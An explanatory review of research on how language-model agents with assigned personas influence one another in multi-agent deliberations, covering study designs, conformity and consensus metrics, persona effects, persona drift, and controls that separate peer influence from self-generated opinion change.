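# Persuasion among language-model personas: how influence works in synthetic deliberation

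## What synthetic deliberation is and how influence in it is measured

Synthetic deliberation is a discussion held only among AI agents, each of which has a different persona or represents a different viewpoint. An agent here is a language model running in a loop, where it reads messages, writes replies and may take other actions. Its persona is an identity set out in its instructions, such as an age, a profession, a political view or a moral theory. People stage these discussions to explore a question from several sides, to reach a decision, or to imitate how a public would argue. In each case, they assume that one agent's message can change another agent's view, but whether it does is harder to establish than it looks from a transcript.

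### One run, step by step

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, staged discussions of Korean policy questions in a format that many studies share. One question was whether to solve environmental problems through stronger penalties and law enforcement or through voluntary efforts by citizens and firms first. Each discussion had six agents, all copies of one model. Each agent received a profile giving age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a short life story.

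Before anyone speaks, every agent answers a stance probe, a fixed question that the researchers ask outside the discussion. The agent must choose one of the two positions. Its answer never enters the conversation, and nobody reminds the agent of it later. The researchers use these answers to place three agents on each side.

The agents then speak once each, in random order. The first speaker sees its profile, the issue, the two positions and a note that no one has spoken yet, and writes two to four sentences. These go into a shared transcript, which each later speaker reads in full before adding its own turn. When the round ends, all six agents answer the stance probe again, this time after reading the transcript. Two more rounds follow, so the last speaker of the third round reads 17 earlier turns, two of them its own. An agent's only memory is its profile and the transcript, which are sent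 to the model again at every call.

The run stops after three rounds, with 18 speeches and 24 probes, whether or not the agents agree. Jang and colleagues then count how many of the six agents chose each position in the last probe, rather than holding a final vote. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over the three rounds. On six of the seven questions where an even split was possible, that split turned into a clear majority.

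Other designs end in a group answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes a framework in which the agents vote and hold another round if there is a tie. In *Stay Focused* (2025), the agents vote at the end of every round, so there is always a current answer to evaluate. Other researchers let the discussion continue until everyone agrees or the rounds run out. The stopping rule matters because a discussion that can end only in agreement will produce more agreement.

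### Pairs, rooms and networks

The smallest layout is a pair of agents, which is also the easiest to interpret because any influence can have only one source. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave two agents conflicting, prewritten answers to a science question. Each agent read the other's answer, then revised its own or stood by it. They also ran an asymmetric version on contested claims, in which a persuader argued and they measured the persuadee's stance.

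In a shared room, such as the Korean one, every agent reads what all the others write. When agents speak in turn, later speakers can answer arguments from the same round, but when they all write at once, each responds to the previous round. Some frameworks also let agents see only a fixed number of past rounds.

A network restricts who reads whom. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran 25 agents for ten rounds on questions such as abortion and immigration. Each agent read its own last text and those of its neighbours, of whom it had 24 in the fully connected network and about six in the sparser ones. The agents also declared a stance and a confidence, but the researchers hid these from the other agents and shared only the written reasoning. A separate model rated the stance of each text on a seven-step scale from strongly against to strongly for.

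The scoring model makes mistakes. It matched a human annotator exactly on 61.8% of texts and came within one step on 92.5%, and its errors were mostly towards the extreme. A forced choice between two positions avoids such misreadings, but it doesn't detect when an agent goes from barely in favour to strongly in favour.

### Where the practice came from

Synthetic deliberation grew out of multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023 to improve reasoning and factual accuracy. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) still uses this arrangement, with three agents. Agreement on an arithmetic problem is useful only when the answer is correct, which a researcher can check against a key, but there is no such key for questions about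 abortion or industrial policy.

In January 2025, Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam proposed "synthetic deliberation" in *Thinking with Many Minds* as an aid to a single decision-maker. People find it hard to hold several stakeholders' views in mind without blurring them together, so Park and colleagues suggested assigning each view to a language model and observing the debate. In their demonstration, three simulated executives form opinions separately and then discuss an investment in green technology. The discussion proceeds in rounds until they converge or reach a preset limit, and the human decides what to make of the result.

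Park and colleagues distinguished synthetic deliberation from agent-based models, older simulations in which many simple agents follow fixed rules and the researcher looks for the likely outcome. They meant synthetic deliberation to widen a person's thinking, not to forecast outcomes. They also treated how much agents yield to one another as a setting the user controls, from no mutual influence to immediate convergence. In later experiments, researchers have mostly had to discover how much agents yield, which depends on the model, the prompts and the layout.

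### ADEPT: one dilemma, two panels

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, gives a concrete picture of what such a discussion can offer. Zohny built ADEPT, the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit, and put a triage problem to it. A regional health system in England expects 58 patients who need a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The panel must recommend one of four rules:

- Dynamic prognosis: ventilators go to the patients most likely to survive, with a reassessment every 48 hours, and staff may withdraw a machine and give it to someone else.
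- Tie-break lottery: patients rank by prognosis, and a lottery settles ties for the last machine, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
- One-shot allocation: staff allocate once and never withdraw a machine in order to reallocate it.
- Essential-worker bonus: as in dynamic prognosis, with an extra point for essential workers.

Six personas, all running on OpenAI's o3 model, gave opening statements and rebuttals, then voted by secret ballot. Zohny ran the debate twice, keeping four of the personas the same. The other two in the first debate were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who stresses relationships and trust. A deontologist, who reasons from universal duties, and a legal arbiter replaced them in the second.

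| Persona | Vote in panel 1 | Vote in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Dynamic prognosis | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Dynamic prognosis | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | One-shot allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | not seated |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | not seated |
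| Deontologist | not seated | One-shot allocation |
| Legal arbiter | not seated | Tie-break lottery |

Both panels chose the lottery rule by four votes to two, but with different coalitions. According to the paper's vote tables, three of the four personas who served on both panels changed their votes, although the abstract reports that all four did. Their reasoning also changed. In the first debate, the consequentialist argued that dynamic prognosis would save roughly six to nine more people than fixed allocation. The second panel included a lawyer who warned that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment to help a third party. There, the consequentialist weighed the harm from litigation and lost public trust, and favored the lottery.

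The design cannot show whether the lawyer persuaded the consequentialist. Zohny ran each panel only once, and the model's output is partly random, so a second run of the first panel might have produced different votes too. The personas also didn't vote before the debate, so their starting positions are unknown. Argument may have had little effect even on the majority that both panels share, because Zohny raises the possibility that the underlying model leans towards compromise options that sound fair.

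### What counts as influence

In measurement, influence means a change in one agent's stance that would not have happened without another agent. A transcript alone cannot show this. Even if it includes an agent's statement that another agent convinced it, the first agent might have changed its answer anyway, because language models often give different answers when asked the same question again.

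Measuring influence therefore takes a second run in which the other agent is missing and everything else stays the same. Jang and colleagues use a sealed monologue, in which each agent speaks for as many rounds but sees only its own turns, and much of the movement in their rooms shows up there as well. Fadel and colleagues generate the first round once and use it for both the group run and the solitary one, so any difference between them must arise after the agents begin to read each other. (A discussion that one model writes by itself, playing all the parts, offers no such comparison, because there is no separate listener to isolate.)

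The definition leaves out influence that keeps an agent's stance from changing. An agent that would have drifted away from its position on its own may hold it because two allies keep repeating it. Comparing agents' final stances in the two runs detects such cases, while counting stance changes within the discussion does not.

### Three meanings of amplification

Papers on agent discussions often report that interaction "amplifies" an opinion or a bias. The word covers several different events.

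Group discussion sometimes leaves agents with more extreme stances than they started with. Fadel and colleagues coded stances from −1 to +1, with zero as neutral. At the start, the agents' average distance from neutral was 0.70, with 12 agents on each side and one undecided. After ten rounds of discussion the average distance was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for the same agents working alone. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. The scoring model's tendency to choose extreme labels could inflate all of these figures, but it scored both conditions, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between the group and solo results. The agents' models were small, with seven to eight billion parameters.

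Amplification can also mean that an argument reaches more agents. In a sparse network, an agent addresses only its neighbours, so its argument travels further only if they repeat it. This repetition can extend the agent's influence without making any stance more extreme. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that a stereotyped answer planted in a single agent can spread this way, and that communication could carry bias to more than 80% of the agents in a system.

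The remaining sense concerns the person who reads the result. Three agents that agree look like three pieces of evidence, even if two of them copied the third. Batra and colleagues put a number on the discount. If ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly, three voters carry the weight of

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0 the formula gives three, and with ρ at 1 it gives one. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left three agents worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. Agents that spent the same twelve rounds reconsidering alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. So even without discussion, copies of one model fall well short of three separate opinions, and debate removes most of what remained.

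### Biases that appear only in discussion

A group can display a bias that its members do not show when a researcher questions them one at a time. One way this happens is that small individual leans compound. If each of 25 agents, asked alone, picks option A 55% of the time, a modest test might not detect the lean. But if groups settle on whichever option starts with a majority, every agent will finish on A in about 69% of groups. Real debates behave roughly like this. When Batra and colleagues' groups began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, they adopted the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases.

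Agents can also be biased about other agents, which doesn't show when each answers alone. Li and colleagues kept a pair's two opening answers fixed and swapped only the personas attached to them, "man" and "woman". In their illustrative case, the woman persona's answer was 8.4% more likely to become the final one, a bias that questioning either agent alone about science would not reveal. They also cite Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who found that collective biases arose among agents that were initially unbiased as individuals.

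Testing agents one at a time may still reveal biases that contribute to a group's behavior. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mathematically models societies of 100 agents, some of which are less tolerant of members of the other class. An audit of one agent can detect that prejudice but cannot predict whether the society will split along class lines, because that depends on both how strong the bias is and how many agents have it.

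### Stance shift, consensus rate and conformity rate

Most of the experiments report some version of three quantities. Stance shift is the change in an agent's or group's stance over the discussion. The consensus rate is the share of runs that end in agreement. The conformity rate is the share of disagreements in which an agent drops its own position for another's.

In a made-up example, two agents have a discussion that is run 100 times. Agent A starts at "yes", coded +1, and agent B at "no", coded −1, so each pair's average starts at zero. Here are two possible sets of results.

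| | Results 1 | Results 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B comes over to "yes" | 50 runs | 30 runs |
| A comes over to "no" | 10 runs | 30 runs |
| Neither moves | 40 runs | 40 runs |
| Consensus rate | 60% | 60% |
| Conformity rate, both agents pooled | 30% | 30% |
| Conformity rate of B towards A | 50% | 30% |
| Conformity rate of A towards B | 10% | 30% |
| Average stance shift of the pair | +0.4 | 0 |

The consensus rate is the same in both columns, although A dominates the first and neither agent dominates the second. The pooled conformity rate doesn't show this difference either. Only the rates by direction show who gave way to whom, so Li and colleagues calculate a separate rate for each ordered pair of personas. The average stance shift is zero in the second column, even though 60 agents changed their position. Two agents that revise at the same time may also swap positions and still disagree,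 and the consensus rate doesn't measure that change.

A rate by direction still doesn't isolate influence, because it includes changes an agent would have made on its own. If B abandons "no" in 20 of 100 runs when asked again in isolation, then perhaps 30 of its 50 conversions in the first column are due to A. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They took exam questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed, giving 5,200 combinations of agent and question. They excluded 1,923 of these (37%) because the agent changed its answer when told to reconsider without seeing the other answers. In 960 of the remaining 3,277, the agent adopted another's answer after seeing what the others had chosen, a strict conformity rate of 29.3%. Counting every change after exposure would have given 46.9%. Even the stricter figure probably includes some chance changes,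 since an agent that keeps its answer in one solitary trial might not in the next.

Conformity rates also depend heavily on the pressure applied, so rates from different study designs can't be compared directly. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model answers after seeing seven participants give the same wrong answer. This is a version of Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people went along with a unanimous group on about 32% of the critical trials. The rate from this design measures how often a model gives in to a group, while a rate from a pair measures the influence of one other agent.

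In larger groups, even the direction of influence is hard to determine. Suppose six agents start split three against three and end unanimous. One strong speech may have converted all three opponents. It may instead have converted one, whose concession then persuaded the other two, making the decisive speaker a member of the losing side. Or all three might have switched without hearing from the others. The final count is six to zero in each case, so distinguishing them requires rerunning the discussion without a particular speaker or message.

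## How a persona changes an agent's opinions and its way of arguing

A persona can change the stance an agent starts with, as well as how the agent argues and how easily it gives way once another agent disagrees. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, in which pairs of agents argued about who was to blame in real personal disputes that human readers had already judged.

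### 131 disputes and 500 personas

The disputes come from Scruples, a collection of Reddit anecdotes with readers' verdicts on who was in the wrong. Liu and colleagues chose 131 relationship cases in which readers' votes split evenly between blaming the narrator and blaming the other people in the story, with more than five votes on each side. GPT-4o then rewrote each case as a first-person account of about 200 words.

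Each persona combined one value from each of six dimensions:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Political ideology | four combinations of libertarian or authoritarian with left or right, such as libertarian-left |
| Personality | one of the Big Five traits set high or low, the other four neutral |
| Country | Brazil, China, France, India, Nigeria or the United States |
| Social class | upper, middle or lower |
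| Age | five ages, ten years apart, from 20 to 60 |
| Gender | female, male or non-binary |

The Big Five are the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The values in the table allow 10,800 combinations, and Liu and colleagues drew 500 of them at random. They used the models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

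Each persona first judged the disputes alone, as an outside observer. It wrote about 250 words of reasoning and gave a rating from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame). For each dispute, Liu and colleagues then randomly picked ten pairs of personas that had judged it differently. Each pair debated for up to five turns, in which each agent read the other's argument, replied in about 200 words and rated the dispute again.

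The instructions told agents that they could keep or change their rating, and that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency". This made it respectable to concede, so agents probably agreed more often than they would have if they had been told to defend a position.

### Starting judgments

Political ideology and personality changed the starting ratings most. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, age also had a statistically significant effect, but gender, country and social class did not. Agents assigned different social classes may therefore start with similar views, at least on quarrels between friends and relatives. Class might matter more in a debate about taxes.

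Most of the models judged the narrator more harshly than the human readers did. Since the readers split evenly, a model that matched them would average about 3. Without a persona, Claude averaged 2.63 and Llama 2.61, and every persona group in these two models also averaged below 3. But Qwen3 without a persona averaged 3.15, slightly on the narrator's side. The comparison with humans is only approximate, because the readers voted on the original posts and the models judged GPT-4o's shorter versions.

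GPT-4o also blamed the narrator more with any of the personas than with none, while Llama blamed the narrator less when it had one. So some of a persona's effect seems to come from having a persona at all, whatever its traits, and the direction depends on the model. These shifts don't show that a Nigerian or 60-year-old persona judges as real Nigerians or 60-year-olds do. Researchers have to check that against surveys.

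### Consensus rate and self-alignment rate

Liu and colleagues judge a persona's persuasiveness mainly by the consensus rate of its debates and by its self-alignment rate, the share of debates in which the persona ends with the answer it started with. They interpret a high self-alignment rate as success against an opposing view.

Neither measure counts how many opponents a persona persuades. Suppose three personas each have 100 debates against similar opponents. In each debate the persona gives in, the opponent gives in, or neither does.

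| | Yielding persona | Forceful persona | Stubborn persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona gives in | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Opponent gives in | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Neither gives in | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Consensus rate | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Self-alignment rate | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Opponents persuaded | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The yielding persona reaches consensus twice as often as the forceful one because it keeps giving in, but it persuades a third as many opponents. Its giving in shows up in the self-alignment rate. However, that rate is the same for the forceful and stubborn personas, even though the forceful one persuades three times as many opponents as the stubborn one.

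In this simplified case, the two measures together give the missing number. Let P be the share of debates in which the opponent gives in, and Y the share in which the persona does. The consensus rate is C = P + Y and the self-alignment rate is A = 1 − Y, so

P = C + A − 1

For the forceful persona, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3. The formula is only approximate for a five-point rating, because both agents can abandon their starting answers for one in between.

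### Are liberal and open personas more persuasive?

Liu and colleagues found that libertarian-left personas did best among the four ideologies and authoritarian-right personas did poorly. High openness, agreeableness and extraversion were also associated with greater success. One version of the abstract reports "higher consensus and win rates" for liberal and open personas, but the version in the conference proceedings mentions only higher consensus.

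Personas low in openness or agreeableness kept their own answers more often than others, so open and agreeable personas may reach consensus more often because they give in more often. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) supports this explanation, because its agents changed their beliefs at different rates depending on how open-minded the researchers told them to be. By the formula above, an open persona persuades more opponents than a closed one only if its lead in consensus rate is larger than its deficit in self-alignment rate.

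Another difficulty is that comparing agents with high and low openness also means comparing their politics and supposed intelligence, because the persona descriptions mention both. An agent with high openness is told "Your intellect is sharp and your views are liberal", while the low-openness description includes conservative views, little imagination and not much intellect.

The personas also argued for different sides. A trait that changes an agent's starting judgment also changes which position it defends, so a persona may win because its position is easier to argue or closer to what the model would answer anyway. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models persuade better when they defend positions they already favored. If a model leans liberal, its liberal personas would have this advantage without being better at arguing. A researcher would have to assign the same position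 to different personas to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the position.

The debate instructions gave the opponent the speaker's argument but not the speaker's profile. The differences between personas therefore can't come from the opponent's reaction to the speaker's stated gender or nationality, unless the speaker mentioned its identity in the argument.

### Disagreeable agents win more often

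In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested how personality affects which agents prevail in a group. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. They answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, with the weaker agents speaking first, and decided by majority vote. The researchers had also recorded each model's answers when it worked alone, so they could see whose answer the group adopted when the two models initially disagreed. They used 798 questions and ten pairings of models.

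Without personality instructions, the stronger agent's answer won 58.8% of these disagreements. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a personality instruction changed the influence of the side that received it.

| Trait in the instructions | Stronger agent receives it | Both weaker agents receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | +9.55 | +4.84 |
| High agreeableness | −11.07 | −3.76 |
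| Low extraversion | −4.14 | −3.94 |
| High extraversion | −3.04 | −3.92 |

Low agreeableness helped whichever side had it. The stronger agent needed at least one weaker agent to adopt its answer, because a lone holdout loses the vote two to one, so stubbornness alone can't explain its gain. An agent that refuses to concede probably gets more rounds to make its case.

A side lost three to four points whether its extraversion was set high or low, so any personality instruction may slightly hurt a side. That could also explain why the weaker agents lost about as much under high agreeableness. High extraversion made the arguments longer but not more influential.

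These results count against the idea that agreeable agents are persuasive, but Xu and colleagues did not test openness or political ideology. They also used questions with correct answers, and the stronger model answered more of them correctly. Persistence may help most when the persistent agent is right, and it is unclear what would give an agent the same advantage in a dispute over who wronged whom.

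Speaking order mattered even more than personality. When the stronger agent spoke first, it won 79.8% of disagreements, 21 points more than when it spoke last. Liu and colleagues found no effect of order in GPT-4o or Llama, but they tested only its effect on confidence and the consensus rate. The consensus rate would stay the same even if the first speaker won more of the agreements.

### Appeals to logic, emotion and credibility

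Liu and colleagues also scored the agents' arguments on Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: logos (reasoning and evidence), pathos (emotion), and ethos (the speaker's credibility). The table gives average scores for some personas at the first and last turns.

| Persona | Logic | Emotion | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | 3.67 → 3.54 | 2.78 → 2.56 | 2.94 → 2.95 |
| High neuroticism | 3.30 → 3.37 | 3.49 → 3.23 | 2.62 → 2.48 |
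| High agreeableness | 3.30 → 3.06 | 3.43 → 3.40 | 2.93 → 2.96 |
| Low agreeableness | 3.43 → 3.22 | 2.69 → 2.27 | 1.95 → 1.50 |
| Libertarian-left | 3.32 → 3.23 | 3.22 → 3.03 | 2.58 → 2.38 |
| Libertarian-right | 3.52 → 3.41 | 2.81 → 2.55 | 2.52 → 2.30 |

Most personas relied mainly on logic, and personality changed the mix of appeals more than demographics did. Highly neurotic and highly agreeable personas used more emotion than logic, while disagreeable ones made little attempt to appear credible. Libertarian-left personas were more emotional than libertarian-right ones. The opening scores for logic all fell between 3.30 and 3.48 across ages, genders, countries and classes.

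The appeals generally weakened as the debates went on. With the personas sorted into 21 groups by age, gender, country, class and ideology, emotional appeals declined significantly in all 21, appeals to credibility in 20 and appeals to logic in 14. Liu and colleagues describe this as more tempered argument.

Some of the decline may come from the instructions. Agents had about 250 words for their opening statement and had to reflect every aspect of their identity, while in later turns they had 200 words and only had to justify their decision. Shorter texts that say less about the speaker leave less room for emotion and credentials, so both could decline even if the debate itself had no effect on them.

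### Confidence rises either way

Liu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the rating it chose. The typical probability was between 70% and 83% at the start, depending on the persona group, and at least 98% in every group by the last turn. It rose whether or not the agent had changed its rating.

Because the increase follows both winning and losing an argument, it provides little evidence about the quality of the arguments. By the last turn, the agent's context includes its own earlier reasoning and ratings, and it may be continuing the pattern. Liu and colleagues had no control in which agents reconsider alone, such as the sealed monologue that Jang and colleagues use, so they cannot tell how much of the increase or the stance change depends on having an opponent.

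The link between confidence and persuasion is also unclear. The paper's discussion describes libertarian-left personas as the most confident and authoritarian-right personas as among the least confident. In the appendix, however, authoritarian-right personas started out more confident than libertarian-left ones (about 80% versus 74%), and by the end both groups were equally confident.

Liu and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, so they can't show what a persona does in a group where it might find allies. All the debates were in English, including those with Brazilian and Chinese personas, and the anecdotes came from Reddit, whose users are largely Western. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond to personas differently.

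### Personas that slip during a discussion

All of this assumes that an agent keeps its persona once the discussion begins. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) ran an early test of that assumption in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss survey questions about international relations in groups of five. Each agent answered privately beforehand, and the researchers excluded any whose answer did not fit the survey results for its country. The remaining agents answered privately again after the discussion.

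Baltaji and colleagues looked for three kinds of failure:

- Conformity: during the discussion, an agent expresses a view that matches its teammates' but differs from its private answers before and after.
- Confabulation: an agent's final private answer matches neither its first answer nor anything that anyone proposed in the discussion.
- Impersonation: an agent speaks as someone of another nationality. In a debate about admitting Ukraine to the European Union, for example, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent".

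The agent that opened the discussion often stated a different opinion from the one it had given in private, even though no one else had spoken and it knew only who else was in the group. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to perceived peer pressure, because it happened more often in groups with more varied opinions. But opinions may also vary more on questions where the model's answers are unstable, and the opening agent might have changed its answer on those questions even without knowing who the others were.

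This study has another version, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024). The two versions differ on how common the rarer failures are and on whether agents are less stable when told to debate and defend their views or when told to collaborate.

| Failure | Version | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, share of messages | *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* | 3.12% | 0.26% |
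| Impersonation, share of messages | *Persona Inconstancy* | 0.018% | about 0.5% |
| Confabulation, share of final answers | *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* | 15.59% | 8.85% |
| Confabulation, share of final answers | *Persona Inconstancy* | 1.1% | 1.64% |

Debate instructions make both failures more common in the first version and less common in the second, yet according to both abstracts they increase instability. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) repeats this claim in its overview of earlier work. The study's list of failures is more useful than its rates, because the figures conflict and the model is now several generations old.

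As a rough baseline, 14.5% of agents in the debate condition of *Persona Inconstancy* changed their private answer even when all five had started in agreement. Among lone dissenters, 46% changed their answer, mostly to the group's. The gap suggests that disagreement matters, but some of the dissenters would probably have changed their answer anyway.

### Personas fade in newer models too

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in recent models. The researchers gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open-weight models the persona of a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation lasted 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student showed ADHD symptoms, on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The raters saw only those four turns and did not know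 the persona.

In the 200 conversations without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. Based on the fitted rate of decline for later turns, the student lost about eight points between the first and second ratings, when it had spoken only four times. Agents in synthetic deliberation often speak that many times, so drift may affect even short discussions.

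Part of the fall may have occurred because a student who has already described the day's troubles has less reason to mention them again. But repeating the persona description during the conversation slowed the fall, which suggests that the effect of the original instructions also weakened.

A stance probe can miss this kind of drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still gave answers that fit their persona when asked directly, while their behavior in open conversation moved away from it. In a deliberation, a conservative persona might thus keep choosing the conservative option in the probe while its speeches, the only output the other agents read, lose whatever was distinctive about them.

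*SPASM* (2026) describes a broader probe. Outside the dialogue, the researchers ask an agent about its concerns, emotions and motivation, before the conversation and again at intervals. They convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate

drift at turn t = cosine distance between the answer at turn t and the answer before the conversation

The distance is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the answers diverge in meaning. It detects changes that a choice between two positions would miss. But it doesn't show whether the persona is fading or a good argument has changed the agent's concerns, so a deliberation would still need a comparison run without the other agents.

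An agent can also be inconsistent before any drift sets in. *PICon* (2026) compares eight persona agents with 63 people over a series of linked questions. It checks whether they contradict themselves, contradict known facts, or change their answers when asked again. None of the agents does well on all three checks.

Topic also seems to affect how well a model stays in character, at least for the default character that developers train into it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models moved furthest from that character in conversations about therapy and philosophy and stayed close to it when coding or writing. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that agents with assigned personas can instead drift back towards the model's default during long dialogues.

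Leins and colleagues tried several ways to keep the persona in place. Repeating the full description three times during the conversation gave a final score of 13.2, and a two-sentence reminder gave 10.9. The best method used a separate model to compare the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and write a specific correction when the two had diverged. The final score was then 18.9, still well below the starting score.

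In a deliberation, this last method could interfere with persuasion. If the monitored traits include political views, an agent that has accepted an opponent's argument would appear to have drifted, and the correction would push it back to its original opinion.

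## How much of the opinion change comes from other agents

An agent's stance can change without any persuasion. Its persona may drift, it may answer differently because it is asked the same question again, or it may talk itself into a new position while writing its own arguments. All of these can look like persuasion in a discussion, so Jang and colleagues tried to tell them apart by rerunning their Korean discussions with parts of the exchange removed. Most of the opinion change remained when the agents could not read one another's messages.

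### Opinions that change without an argument

Setting a language model's temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness in its answers, because the model then picks the word it rates most probable. Jang and colleagues did this for their stance probes, but asking again still changed between 5% and 30% of answers, depending on the model. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, avoids this noise by calculating a model's belief from the probabilities of all its possible answers. Repeated measurements then agree to within 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The belief itself can still drift over a conversation, and in Dhayalkar's simulations each model's own drift had a large effect on where the population's beliefs ended up.

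Irrelevant text can change a model's answers too. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, created personas of the 526 voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberation event. As a control, they gave the personas Wikipedia articles on topics like pasta, gardening and chess. On a scale from 0 to 10, the GPT-5.1 personas and the Gemini 2.0 Flash personas both became 0.75 points less hostile towards the opposing party. The real voters, who had deliberated about policy, became only 0.21 points less hostile. A before-and-after comparison can therefore show a large change even when the agent has read nothing relevant.

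### The same rooms with the other agents removed

Jang and colleagues ran their discussions on six models, with GPT-6-sol as the main one. The questions concerned environmental policy and South Korea's low birth rate. Starting from evenly split rooms, the researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | What an agent reads before answering | Does it speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Live debate | Everyone's turns | Yes |
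| Sealed monologue | Only its own turns | Yes |
| Re-ask | No discussion | No |
| Position restated | Everyone's turns, after one line in the first speaking prompt names its starting side | Yes |

Across the six models, 41 to 50% of agents changed sides in live debate and 39 to 44% in monologues. Re-asking the question changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers, but the rooms stayed close to an even split, so the changes must have roughly cancelled out. In the monologues, most rooms moved clearly to one side. Writing arguments seems to push a room toward one side, even when no other agent reads them.

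The table shows the positions GPT-6-sol's rooms ended on, and the share of the Korean public and of the personas that favored the same position. The "no persona" column shows the model's answers when it was given no identity.

| Position A, and the alternative | Public | No persona | Personas | On A after debate, of 6 | On A after monologue, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 100% | 90% | 5.70 | 5.70 |
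| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 18% | 43% | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70% | 1% | 97% | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 51% | 100% | 12% | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare support before a better curriculum | 58% | 100% | 79% | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56% | 0% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved housing | 53% | 49% | 98% | 5.70 | 5.55 |

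An eighth question, on work and family, had too few personas on one side to fill a balanced room. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was within half an agent per room. Qwen-3.8-flash was the exception, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.68 more agents on Position A after a debate than after a monologue.

The way Jang and colleagues chose personas for the rooms could have exaggerated the movement. When 98% of personas prefer one housing policy, only about a dozen of the 640 are available for the other side, and they may have the least stable answers. If so, re-asking them should also have tipped the rooms, but it didn't. When the researchers also left out questions with fewer than 30 personas on the smaller side, the difference between debate and monologue was still below half an agent in every model.

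Some agents may never have defended the position they are counted as abandoning. Nobody reminds an agent of its answer to the first probe, so an agent included as a supporter of voluntary efforts could argue for stricter penalties from its first turn and still count as having changed its mind.

The transcripts give little sign of any of this. Jang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the speeches. The debates appeared to grow more responsive, with the average score for replying to a specific earlier point rising from 0.70 to 0.94 out of 1 between the first and third rounds. Yet the monologues scored at least as high as the debates for justification, respect and appeals to the common good. Rooms in which no agent changed sides also scored higher for respect than live ones, at 1.95 versus 1.25 out of 2. The justification scores are the least reliable, because two human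 annotators hardly agreed on them either.

### The part that depended on peers

Opposite changes in different rooms can cancel out in these averages. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared debates and monologues room by room, using a second run of each monologue to estimate the noise:

excess = |debate − monologue| − |monologue − rerun|

Each term is the number of agents on Position A at the end. If a room ends with four in the debate, two in the monologue and three in the rerun, the debate differs from the monologue by two agents and the two monologues differ by one, so the excess is one agent. An average excess of zero would mean that a debate differs from a monologue no more than two monologues differ from each other.

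The average effect for GPT-6-sol was 0.32 agents per room. The other models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero in five of the six models. In individual answers, GPT-6-sol's debates differed from its monologues by 4.6 percentage points more than two monologues differed from each other, so peers affected the final side of roughly one agent in twenty.

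Most of this effect came from the question about penalties and voluntary efforts, where GPT-6-sol's excess was 1.2 agents per room. That was also the only question on which this model's personas were closely divided. On the others, at least 79% favored one side, and the rooms mostly ended nearly unanimous with or without discussion. Peers may have more influence where a model has no strong leaning.

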